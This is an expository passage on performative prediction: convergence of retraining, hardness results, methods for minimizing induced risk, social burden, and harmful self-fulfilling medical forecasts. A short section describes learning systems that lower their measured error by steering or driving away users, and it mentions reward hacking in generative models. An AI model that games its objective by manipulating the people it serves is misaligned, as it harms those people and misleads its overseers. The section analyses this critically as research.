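Perdomo and colleagues give conditions under which retraining always converges to a stable model. The loss must be γ-strongly convex, meaning its curvature in θ is at least γ in every direction. It must also be β-smooth, meaning its gradient changes by at most β times the distance that the data point or the parameters move. If the distribution map is ε-sensitive with ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

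The proof takes two models a distance r apart and retrains each once. The distributions they induce are at most εr apart, by sensitivity. The average gradients on these distributions then differ by at most βεr at any given point, by smoothness. Because the curvature is at least γ, this difference shifts the minimum by at most βεr/γ. The retrained models are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the originals. This factor is below 1, so further rounds bring all starting points to the same limit. For the coin, γ and β are both 2, so each round shrinks the distance to the stable model to ε = 0.25 of its previous value.

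The loss must be curved to guarantee that retraining converges. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the loss βyθ, which is linear in θ. Here θ ranges from −1 to 1, and deploying θ sets the outcome y to εθ. If θ is positive, so is y, and the best response to the new data is −1. The next round gives 1, and retraining alternates between the two forever, however small ε is. A quadratic penalty adds curvature, but *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* warns that it can eliminate the meaningful stable models.

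Retraining can converge to the worst model available. The example from *Outside the Echo Chamber*, with induced risk −θ²/4, meets all the conditions of the theorem. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75. If the learner starts at θ = 10, one of the two best models in the permitted range, it moves to 7.5, then to about 5.6, and converges to 0, where the induced risk is highest.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that every stable model is close to every induced-optimal one if the response is weak enough. If moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most L, the distance between the two models is at most 2Lε/γ. On the stable model's data, the induced-optimal model's loss exceeds the stable model's by at least γ/2 times the squared distance between the models. On its own data, the induced-optimal model's loss is no higher than the stable model's loss on the stable model's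 data. Switching to its own data must therefore lower the induced-optimal model's loss by at least γ/2 times the squared distance. Sensitivity limits that reduction to Lε times the distance, which gives the bound.

In the coin example, limiting θ to at most 0.5 ensures that every forecast is a probability. L is then 1, and by the theorem the two models can be at most 0.25 apart. They are 0.13 apart. In the example where retraining finds the worst model, the bound is 15, but every permitted model is within 10 of the stable one, so the theorem rules none of them out.

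### The credit simulation

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on records of 18,357 people from a public credit dataset, about 45 percent of whom had defaulted. Applicants could change three of the ten features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open, and how many real estate loans they had. Applicants shifted these features from x to x − εθ, as described earlier, and their labels did not change.

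The bank used logistic regression with a quadratic penalty that made γ about 0.054. Since β was at least 2, the theorem guaranteed convergence only for ε below about 0.027. Of the values the researchers tried, only 0.01 met this condition.

Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones. The researchers also tried a method that needs less computation, which takes a single gradient step after each deployment instead of fitting a new model. It also converged when ε was small, although none of the values met the theorem's condition for that method. The theorem's conditions are therefore stricter than necessary, at least in this experiment. In a version with only two features, retraining ended close to the induced-optimal model when ε was small and oscillated when ε was large.

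These runs treated the dataset as the whole population, whereas a real bank gets a new sample after each deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a trade-off between deploying after every small update and collecting more data to refine the model before deploying it. Waiting reduces the number of deployments but requires more data in total.

### Why 0-1 loss is different

The theorems on convergence and closeness don't apply directly to 0-1 loss. As the threshold rises, a person's 0-1 loss stays the same until the threshold passes them, and then it jumps. The loss therefore has no curvature, and there is no limit on how fast it can change as a person moves. Without curvature, γ is zero, so no positive ε satisfies the condition ε < γ/β.

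The conclusions also fail. The threshold example has an interval of stable thresholds instead of a single one, and their induced risks range from 0 to 0.10.

A lender can retrain with a surrogate such as the logistic loss, usually adding a penalty because the logistic loss alone isn't strongly convex. The theorems then apply to the surrogate, whose minimizer may not be the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes.

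### Strong and abrupt responses

Retraining can fail when εβ/γ is above 1, and until 2026 it was unclear whether another method could efficiently find a stable model in that case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* shows that an efficient general method is very unlikely to exist. Even when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game.

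The proof builds a hard problem into a population's response. Suppose the loss is ½‖θ‖² − θ·z, and deploying θ moves every data point z to g(θ). The best model for the new data is then g(θ), so a stable model is a fixed point of g, a point that g maps to itself. Finding fixed points is hard for some functions. To keep the response weak, the proof uses a g that mostly returns its input and adds only a small amount of one of these hard functions. Any method that explores the response only by retraining needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

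Minimizing induced risk is also hard, as Hardt and colleagues showed for strategic classification. The 2026 work shows that it is PLS-hard even to find a rule that the lender can't improve by changing its decision at a single feature value. It is still an open question how hard it is to find a stable classifier in ordinary strategic classification.

In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid the first of these obstacles by looking for a stable mixture of models instead of a single stable model. A mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss than the mixture on the pooled data that the mixture's models induce.

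Farina and Perdomo obtain such a mixture from an online algorithm, which chooses a new model in every round. An online algorithm has no regret if its average loss is eventually no higher than that of the best fixed model in hindsight, up to a margin that shrinks to zero. They prove that if a deterministic algorithm has this property and the loss is bounded, choosing at random among the models it has deployed gives a nearly stable mixture. The algorithm's guarantee holds even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the loss, so it also holds when people respond to the model, however abruptly. For example, a student's chance of graduating may jump when a prediction falls below the cutoff for extra help.

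The method can be as simple as retraining on all the data collected so far. In the example where no single model is stable, retraining on only the latest data alternates between 0 and 1. Retraining on all past data, starting from 0, gives 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on. These models approach 1/2, which here is also the induced-optimal model.

The result does not apply directly to 0-1 loss. If the permitted rules are "accept everyone" and "reject everyone", an opponent can make a deterministic algorithm wrong in every round, although one of the two rules would have been right at least half the time. The lender can get around this by picking a classifier at random from a finite set, with probabilities it chooses and announces. The expected error is then linear in those probabilities, so standard no-regret algorithms apply. They produce a stable lottery over classifiers, but a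 stable lottery, like a stable threshold, may not have low induced risk.

### The part of the slope that retraining ignores

If the induced risk changes smoothly with θ, its slope has two parts:

∇PR(θ) = E[∇ℓ(Z; θ)] + E[ℓ(Z; θ) ∇log p_θ(Z)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Here p_θ is the probability density of D(θ), and ∇ stands for the rate of change with θ. The first part corresponds to learning and the second to steering, and retraining uses only the first.

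*Adaptive Gradient-Based Methods for a Broader Class of Optimization Problems* (Hamaguchi, Hikima and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shop setting its prices. If sales stayed at their current level, a higher price would always be more profitable. A shop that ignores the second part of the slope therefore keeps raising its prices, even as customers buy less.

For the coin, the first part is 1.5θ − 0.4 and the second is −0.5θ. At the stable model the first part is zero, so retraining stops there. The second part is about −0.13, so raising θ would still lower the induced risk. The two parts cancel at θ = 0.4.

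Following the full slope downhill is sure to lead to the minimum if the induced risk is convex. *Outside the Echo Chamber* gives sufficient conditions for convexity. The loss must be γ-strongly convex in θ and β-smooth in the data, ε must be at most γ/(2β), and the response must satisfy mixture dominance. This last condition involves two datasets for any pair of models: the data induced by a weighted average of their parameters, and a mixture, with the same weights, of the data each model induces. No fixed model may have a higher loss on the first dataset than on the second.

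The limit on ε is half the limit for retraining because of the curvature of the induced risk. Changing the model contributes at least γ to the curvature, and mixture dominance ensures that moving the data doesn't reduce it. The interaction between the two effects counts twice and can subtract up to εβ each time, so the curvature is at least γ − 2εβ. For the coin this bound is 2 − 4ε, which is exactly the curvature of its induced risk. If ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining converges but the induced risk may not be convex, as in the example where retraining found the worst model.

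Some responses keep the induced risk convex however strong they are. For example, suppose that predicting a large winning margin in an election discourages people from voting. If the margin shifts in proportion to the model's parameters and the features stay the same, the induced risk under squared loss is always convex.

Convexity makes the minimum easier to find, but a stable model can still have a higher induced risk than the minimum. In another example from the same work, each outcome is random, with an average equal to the forecast θx and a spread proportional to it. Every forecast is right on average, so every θ is stable and retraining never changes the model. The induced risk is proportional to θ², so it is lowest at θ = 0.

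*Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (Zhao, 2022) replaces strong convexity with weaker conditions on the loss over the optimal model's own data. However, its main theorems assume that the induced-optimal model is also stable. This assumption excludes the coin example unless ε is zero, and more generally the cases where a learner most needs an alternative to retraining.

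### Ways to search for the minimum

Methods for finding the induced-optimal model differ mainly in how much they assume about the response and how many models the lender has to deploy.

| Method | What the lender needs to know | Deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the response | Exactly how people respond | None |
| Estimate the response, then optimize | The general form of the response | Enough different models to fit that form |
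| Estimate the slope from nearby models | That the induced risk changes smoothly | Several for every step |
| Explore with a bandit algorithm | A limit on how fast the data can change | Many, spread over the whole class |

#### Calculating the response

If the lender knows how people respond, it can calculate both parts of the slope from source data. Chen and colleagues did this when they used gradient descent to choose thresholds under replicator dynamics.

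In the credit simulation, the bank could substitute x − εθ for x in the loss before taking the slope. An applicant's risk score θ·x then becomes θ·x − ε‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖² includes only the weights on features that applicants can change. The slope now accounts for the larger drop in scores that larger weights on these features produce. Ordinary retraining misses this effect because it treats the shifted features as fixed.

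The lender doesn't need slopes to choose a single threshold. If it knows that people can move up by 0.2 and keep their labels, it can calculate the induced risk at all 101 thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and choose 0.70, where the risk is lowest. But if it is wrong about how people respond, it can't detect the mistake from this calculation.

#### Estimating the response

A lender that knows only the general form of the response can estimate the details from past deployments. In the coin example, two deployments are enough if we ignore sampling error. Among borrowers with X = 1, 70 percent default when θ = 0 and 80 percent default when θ = 0.4. The default rate rises by 0.25 per unit of θ, so ε = 0.25, and the lender can calculate that the best θ is 0.4. If its estimate of ε is off by 0.05, it chooses 0.33 or 0.5, and the induced risk is at most 0.175, still lower than the stable model's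 0.179.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* analyzes a general version of this method, for responses in which the data shift in proportion to θ. The learner deploys randomly chosen models, estimates the shift by linear regression, and then minimizes the estimated induced risk. With d parameters and about as many measurements per person, this method needs on the order of d/Δ samples to get within Δ of the minimum. A method that treats the induced risk as a black box and only tries small changes to the model needs on the order of d²/Δ². For ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, ignoring constants, the first method needs 1,000 samples and the second needs a million.

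In the credit simulation, estimating the response took a few thousand samples, while the black-box method still hadn't fully converged after a million. Estimating the response was only slightly less accurate when applicants responded strongly (ε = 100) than when they responded weakly, whereas methods based on retraining soon stopped improving at ε = 100. The comparison favors estimating the response, because the simulated applicants responded in exactly the form that method assumed.

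With ε = 0.0001, both methods were also more accurate than the retraining methods. The paper takes this as further evidence that stable models are worse than induced-optimal ones. But applicants barely move at this value of ε, so the two kinds of model should perform almost equally well unless the weights are very large. It seems more likely that the retraining methods hadn't converged.

#### Estimating the slope from nearby models

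The 2026 method of Hamaguchi and colleagues assumes less about the response. The learner knows the type of distribution, for example that daily sales follow a Poisson distribution, but not how the model affects the distribution's parameters. To estimate this effect, the learner raises and lowers each of the model's n parameters slightly, deploys every altered version, and measures how the data change. Each step requires 2n + 1 deployments, or 21 for a model with ten parameters. A variant needs fewer deployments because it reuses most measurements from earlier steps and updates them one parameter at a time.

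They prove that the method approaches a point where the slope of the induced risk is zero (or, at the edge of the permitted range, where the risk does not slope down in any permitted direction). If the risk is not convex, this point may not be the minimum. The proof requires a smooth loss, which excludes 0-1 loss, and requires all models to induce distributions over the same set of possible values, which excludes cases where people gather exactly at a moving threshold. The bound on the number of samples needed is of the same order as for a 2025 black-box method by Hikima and Takeda, so any advantage has to come from performance in practice.

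The new method performed well in all four simulated problems, though estimating the response first and then optimizing was faster when the response was linear. In another problem, the first part of the slope was zero at the starting point. Retraining stayed near the starting value, as did an earlier gradient method that estimates the response from past updates. The method that estimates the response first made some progress, then stalled because it assumed the wrong distribution. The new method and the black-box method came close to the best value. Hamaguchi and colleagues note that their estimates become unreliable when the response is weak, because sampling noise can hide it.

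#### Exploring with a bandit algorithm

Methods that follow the slope can get stuck if the induced risk isn't convex. Bandit algorithms explore the whole class of models and gradually rule out poor choices. In an ordinary bandit problem, each trial reveals only the payoff of the option tried. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* uses the fact that a deployment reveals more, because the lender can calculate the loss of every other model on the new data. This loss, called the decoupled risk, differs from a model's induced risk by at most Lε times the model's distance from the deployed one.

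For the coin, suppose the bank limits θ to between 0 and 0.5, knows that ε is at most 0.25, and has enough data to ignore sampling error. It first deploys θ = 0.2 and measures an induced risk of 0.19. On the resulting data, θ = 0 has a risk of 0.25. Its induced risk can differ from that by at most 0.05, so it is at least 0.20, and the bank can rule out θ = 0 without deploying it. The same calculation rules out every θ below 0.05. If the bank then deploys θ = 0.4 and measures 0.17, it can rule out every θ below about 0.27, including the stable model, and every θ above about 0.48.

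The number of deployments needed rises steeply with the number of parameters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a regret bound under which the average excess risk over T deployments shrinks roughly as T^(−1/(d+2)), where d is at most the number of parameters. If d is ten, halving the bound on the excess risk takes about 4,000 times as many deployments. Zhao notes that exploring the whole class is often infeasible in practice.

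These bounds also don't work for 0-1 loss, since moving a crowd of applicants by 0.01 can change every decision about them. If the classifier is a single threshold, the lender can still try a range of values. In the gaming example, it could deploy the 21 thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and find that 0.70 makes no mistakes. But its average error during the search would be about 0.28, compared with 0.20 if it had kept the source-optimal threshold.

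## Whether low induced risk is a good goal

A lender that has found the rule with the least induced risk still has to decide whether to deploy it. The main argument for deploying it is that induced risk is the error the lender will see after deployment. In the savings example, the rule that accepts levels M and H has a source risk of 0.21, but 33 percent of its decisions are wrong once applicants have responded. A lender that sets aside money for bad loans needs the second figure. Accuracy also matters to applicants, because the mistakes include refusing people who would have repaid and lending to people who can't.

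Minimizing induced risk is harder to defend than measuring it. In that example, the rule with the least induced risk accepts only level H, and it affects applicants as follows.

| Rule | Induced risk | Approved | Would repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept M and H | 0.33 | 100% | 67% |
| Accept only H | 0.07 | 60% | 61% |

The stricter rule is far more accurate, but it leaves 40 percent of people at level L. They are easy to classify because only a tenth of them would repay. The other rule gives them a reason to save, which raises their chance of repaying to 60 percent and makes them harder to classify.

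### Making people easier to predict

Replicator dynamics gives a more extreme case, since approving everyone and rejecting everyone can both reach zero induced risk. They do so entirely by steering the population until everyone repays or everyone defaults.

How much a firm can gain this way depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a measure of this called performative power:

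P = the largest value, over the firm's possible actions f, of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))].

Here z(u) is a person's present data, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and dist is a distance the investigator chooses. In the savings example, suppose the distance is 1 if a person's savings level changes and 0 otherwise. A rule can change the savings level of at most 40 percent of people, so the lender's performative power is 0.4.

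Performative power limits what a firm loses by ignoring steering. Moving one person changes the 0-1 loss on that person by at most 1, so moving from the present data to the data a rule induces changes that rule's error by at most 0.4. The shift can raise the source-optimal rule's error and lower its rival's, so their induced risks differ by at most 0.8. The actual difference is 0.26. A firm with no performative power gains nothing by steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such a firm to a price taker, a business too small to affect the market price.

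Competition matters for the same reason. In a simple model of strategic applicants, a monopoly has the most performative power, and two firms offering perfect substitutes have none.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also show how to estimate performative power, using the example of a shopping comparison site that depends on Google for visitors. An online experiment found that consistently moving the top search result down could divert as much as 66 percent of its traffic. The example assumes that the effect is a fifth smaller for the second result, and uses that smaller figure, about 53 percent, for both positions. It also assumes that 80 percent of the site's visitors come from Google and that the site ranks in the top two for 70 percent of them. Under these assumptions, Google can influence about 30 percent of the site's traffic. This estimate measures what Google could do to the site, not whether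 it has done so.

Researchers also worried that a learning algorithm might find such strategies by itself. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that an algorithm causes in its data through its own predictions or behavior. Its example is a system that recommends stories and is scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Suppose half of the users click on 60 percent of recommended stories and the other half click on 95 percent. If the system predicts a click every time, it is wrong 22.5 percent of the time. If its recommendations drive away the first group, its error falls to 5 percent, even though it has learned nothing new about its users.

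The paper calls an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if it were absent, and warns that changing the learning algorithm or training procedure can reveal it. Retraining doesn't reward a model for steering the data, though the model may shift the data by accident. Methods that minimize induced risk by searching for the induced-optimal model do reward steering, so a deployer that adopts them reveals the incentive on purpose.

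Hardt and Mendler-Dünner summarize later work that found related problems. Taori and Hashimoto (2023) showed that feedback from a model's predictions can amplify biases in a dataset. Martin (2023) showed that such feedback, combined with economic incentives, can favor false positives. Pan and colleagues (2024) showed that it can encourage "reward hacking" in generative models, where a model scores well on its objective in an unintended way, with harms that accuracy tests don't detect.

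### Who pays for the accuracy

Even when a rule makes no mistakes, people may have to spend money or effort to satisfy it. Social burden is the average, over qualified people, of the lowest cost of getting accepted:

Burden(h) = E[min{c(X, x′) : h(x′) = +1} | Y = +1], with (X, Y) drawn from D_S.

In the threshold example with gaming, suppose the effort of a move equals its distance. The induced-optimal threshold is 0.7, and 40 percent of qualified people start below it. They have to move 0.1 on average, so the burden is 0.04. Everyone who moves is qualified, and a threshold of 0.5 would have accepted them all without moving. Qualified applicants therefore make all the effort needed to eliminate the lender's mistakes.

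The burden may not fall equally. Suppose moving costs one group twice as much, so its members can move at most 0.1. Their burden is 0.08, and the lender rejects a fifth of the group's qualified members, those who start between 0.5 and 0.6.

This is the burden in the theorem by Jagadeesan and colleagues, where assuming perfectly rational applicants leads to a higher burden than any other assumption in a broad class. If a lender assumes perfect gaming but nobody in fact reacts, it uses a threshold of 0.7 where 0.5 would have been perfect. Its error rises from 0 to 0.2 and the burden from 0 to 0.04. (The definition counts the cost of reaching the threshold whether or not a person pays it.)

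The theorem doesn't show that the induced-optimal classifier has the highest burden of all classifiers, although Lechner and Urner's summary of it in *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022) suggests that it does. In the threshold example, a threshold of 0.9 has a burden of 0.16, four times that of the induced-optimal threshold. A stable classifier can have a lower burden than the induced-optimal one, as earlier work cited by Jagadeesan and colleagues found. Retraining in the example stops at a threshold of 0.6, where the burden is 0.01 and the induced risk is 0.1.

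Lechner and Urner propose a loss that penalizes manipulation as well as mistakes. Their strategic loss is 1 for a person if either of these holds, and 0 otherwise:

- The classifier gives the wrong label to the person's original features.
- The classifier rejects the original features but would accept others that the person can afford to move to.

The second condition applies regardless of the person's true label. An unqualified person who moves is wrongly accepted, while a qualified person has to bear the burden of moving to get a decision they deserved anyway.

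| Threshold | Induced risk, gaming | Social burden | Strategic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.3 |

The strategic loss is the same for every threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, because each of them gives a fifth of the population a reason to move. It can differ between thresholds when the population is spread unevenly. In an example by Lechner and Urner, people are at levels 1 to 4, those at 3 and 4 are qualified, and anyone can move up one level. Suppose 5 percent are at level 2 and 30 percent at each of levels 3 and 4. Accepting only level 4 has an induced risk of zero, but the 30 percent at level 3 are qualified and have to move up to be accepted, so the strategic loss is 0.30. Accepting levels 3 and 4 lets in the 5 percent who move up from level 2, so its induced risk and strategic loss are both 0.05. The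 second rule has the lower strategic loss here, but the first would have the lower one if level 2 held more people than level 3. The first rule has the lower induced risk whenever anyone is at level 2.

The strategic loss is also easier to learn from data. Lechner and Urner prove that every class with a finite VC dimension is learnable under it, although the learner may have to return a rule from outside the class. Gaming can make such a class unlearnable when the goal is low induced risk. The lender doesn't need to know exactly which moves people can make. The true strategic loss is at most twice the loss calculated from an approximate list of moves, plus a term that measures the effect of errors in the list.

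However, the penalty is crude, because a move that is almost no burden counts as much as one whose burden nearly equals the value of acceptance, and each person's move counts as much as one wrong decision. The loss also penalizes improvement as if it were manipulation. If people who move to a threshold of 0.5 really become qualified, the rule makes no mistakes and a fifth of the population gains a skill, yet the strategic loss is still 0.2.

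### Predictions that come true by doing harm

In medicine, a prediction can be accurate because it led doctors to withhold a treatment that would have worked. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical case. A medical center gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate, and decides to treat only the patients with the better prognosis, whose tumors grow slowly. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center now withholds treatment from patients who would have benefited.

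In an invented example, half of the patients have slow-growing tumors, and 70 percent of them survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumors, 40 percent survive with treatment and 20 percent without. The model predicts survival for the first group and death for the second. On the old records, when everyone received treatment, it was wrong 35 percent of the time. After deployment, the patients predicted to die go untreated and more of them die, so the model's error falls to 25 percent while overall survival falls from 55 to 45 percent.

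Suppose the center always treats the patients whom its classifier expects to survive, and nobody else. There are four possible classifiers.

| Patients predicted to survive, and so treated | Induced risk | Six-month survival |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing only | 0.25 | 45% |
| Everyone | 0.45 | 55% |
| No one | 0.45 | 45% |
| Fast-growing only | 0.65 | 55% |

The induced-optimal classifier treats exactly the wrong patients. The classifier with the most errors is arguably the best for patients, because it keeps survival at 55 percent with half as many treatments.

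Van Amsterdam and colleagues use a different measure of accuracy, the AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random survivor than to a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. In the example, the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.75. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before.

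Their theorem covers a model with one yes-or-no feature. It assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that they now treat only the group with the higher predicted probability of the outcome, and that the mix of patients stays the same. If the outcome is survival and the treatment never reduces anyone's chance of it, the model is always self-fulfilling. Whether it is also harmful depends on the old policy. If doctors used to treat everyone, a higher AUC means that patients with a poor prognosis have lost a treatment that worked. If doctors used to treat no one, a higher AUC means that patients with a good prognosis have gained a treatment that works. The AUC alone therefore can't distinguish harm from benefit. In simulations with moderate treatment effects, some harmful models raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

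Good calibration doesn't show that a deployment helped patients either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in this setting, if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then wherever it changed the treatment, the change had no effect on outcomes. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumors, but only 20 percent survive after deployment. A calibration check would detect this difference, but the forecasts would also have been wrong if the change in treatment had improved survival. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that guidance from American and European drug regulators on monitoring medical AI nevertheless centers on predictive performance.

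Retraining can also make the harm permanent. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9 percent chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance, so these patients go without it and die. The retrained model then predicts a 0 percent chance. If ECMO later improves enough to save such patients, the hospital's data will never show it.

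The same paper describes the opposite error. A model warns that a patient with sepsis will soon have dangerously low blood pressure, doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and the patient is fine. Suppose 70 of 100 high-risk patients would develop low blood pressure without treatment and 20 would with it. The model is wrong 80 times if it warns about all of them and 70 times if it warns about none. Minimizing induced risk would therefore mean giving no warnings, and 50 more patients would develop low blood pressure.

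Perdomo asks whether accurate predictors of events they influence are valuable. He proves that a learner can always find well-calibrated forecasts efficiently, however abruptly outcomes respond to them. But such forecasts can be close to the worst available. In his example, an event's probability is 0.01 above the forecast p when p is at most 0.5, and 0.01 below it otherwise. Randomizing between a forecast of 0.5 and one very slightly higher is almost perfectly calibrated but has a squared loss of about 0.25, while forecasting 0 or 1 has a loss of 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them.

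This is a strong argument for preferring induced risk to calibration as a measure of accuracy, but the example also shows that induced risk ignores how good or bad the outcomes are. If the event is a heart attack, a forecast of 0 leads to one 1 percent of the time and a forecast of 1 leads to one 99 percent of the time, yet both forecasts have the same induced risk.

### Putting welfare into the loss

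One reply is that these examples only show that the deployer chose the wrong loss. Perdomo points out that the induced ℓ-risk allows any loss, including one that ignores accuracy and rewards good outcomes. If the cancer center assigns a loss of 1 to each death and 0.1 to each course of radiotherapy, treating only fast-growing tumors has the lowest expected loss (0.50) and treating only slow-growing tumors has the highest (0.60).

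To calculate these losses, the center has to know how patients fare without radiotherapy, but its old records contain only patients who had it. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict outcomes under each possible treatment. Building these models requires data from large randomized trials, or observational data in which no unrecorded factor affects both the treatment and the outcome. When predictions affect only outcomes, an omnipredictor can be used for many losses, but it also needs randomized data.

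Someone also has to choose the weights. Suppose a lender in the threshold example minimizes its induced risk plus a weight times the social burden. With any weight up to 2.5, it still chooses a threshold of 0.7. With a weight of 5, it chooses 0.6, which has an induced risk of 0.1 and a burden of 0.01. The data don't determine which weight is right, and a private lender has little reason to choose a high one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner observe that a default impoverishes the borrower as well as reducing the lender's profit, and that supervised learning typically leaves out the effect on the borrower.

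A classifier trained to maximize welfare may also no longer forecast outcomes. The best rule for the cancer patients "predicts" survival for those most likely to die, so a hospital that wants to tell patients their prognosis would need a separate model.

### Restricting the permitted rules

A deployer or regulator can limit how much harm a rule may cause, and minimize induced risk among the rules that meet the limit. A cap of 0.01 on social burden would limit the lender to thresholds of at most 0.6. This avoids choosing a weight for harm relative to error, but someone still has to choose the cap and find out how burdensome it is for people to change their features.

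A stricter version allows only rules that give nobody a reason to manipulate their features. In the threshold example, every such rule is wrong about at least half the population. Lechner and Urner describe a similar case in which features are whole numbers and anyone can move up or down by one. The only permitted rules are then to accept everyone or reject everyone.

The deployer could also restrict the learning method to procedures that don't reward a classifier for shifting the data. Retraining meets this condition, but it would leave the lender in the savings example with an error of 0.33 instead of 0.07. The restriction also doesn't prevent accidental harm. The cancer center built its model in the ordinary way, from old records, and did not intend to make its patients' deaths easier to predict.

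*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests that medical models that retrain on their own effects should give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This would slow the kind of loop that took the ECMO forecast from 9 percent to 0, but it would also leave less data to learn from. This approach works best if some doctors have treated patients despite a poor forecast, because only those cases show whether the treatment helps.

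### Reporting both risks

The simplest reply is to publish the source risk next to the induced risk. For the cancer model these are 0.35 and 0.25, and the drop shows that the model's apparent improvement came from a change in the patients' outcomes. The two risks don't show whether that change was good. Risk also drops under the rule that accepts only level H, from 0.29 to 0.07, but there it drops because people saved more and became more likely to repay. A useful report would therefore also give the outcomes, such as the fall in the cancer patients' survival from 55 to 45 percent.

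Comparing the periods before and after deployment can mislead, because treatments, patients and the economy also change for other reasons. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a cluster-randomized trial the best test. Some caregivers, chosen at random, get access to the model and the others don't, and the difference between their patients' outcomes shows whether using the model helps. The hospital could also run the model silently on the second group's records to estimate the model's current source risk. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time patients and treatments may have changed enough that the model needs recalibrating and retesting.
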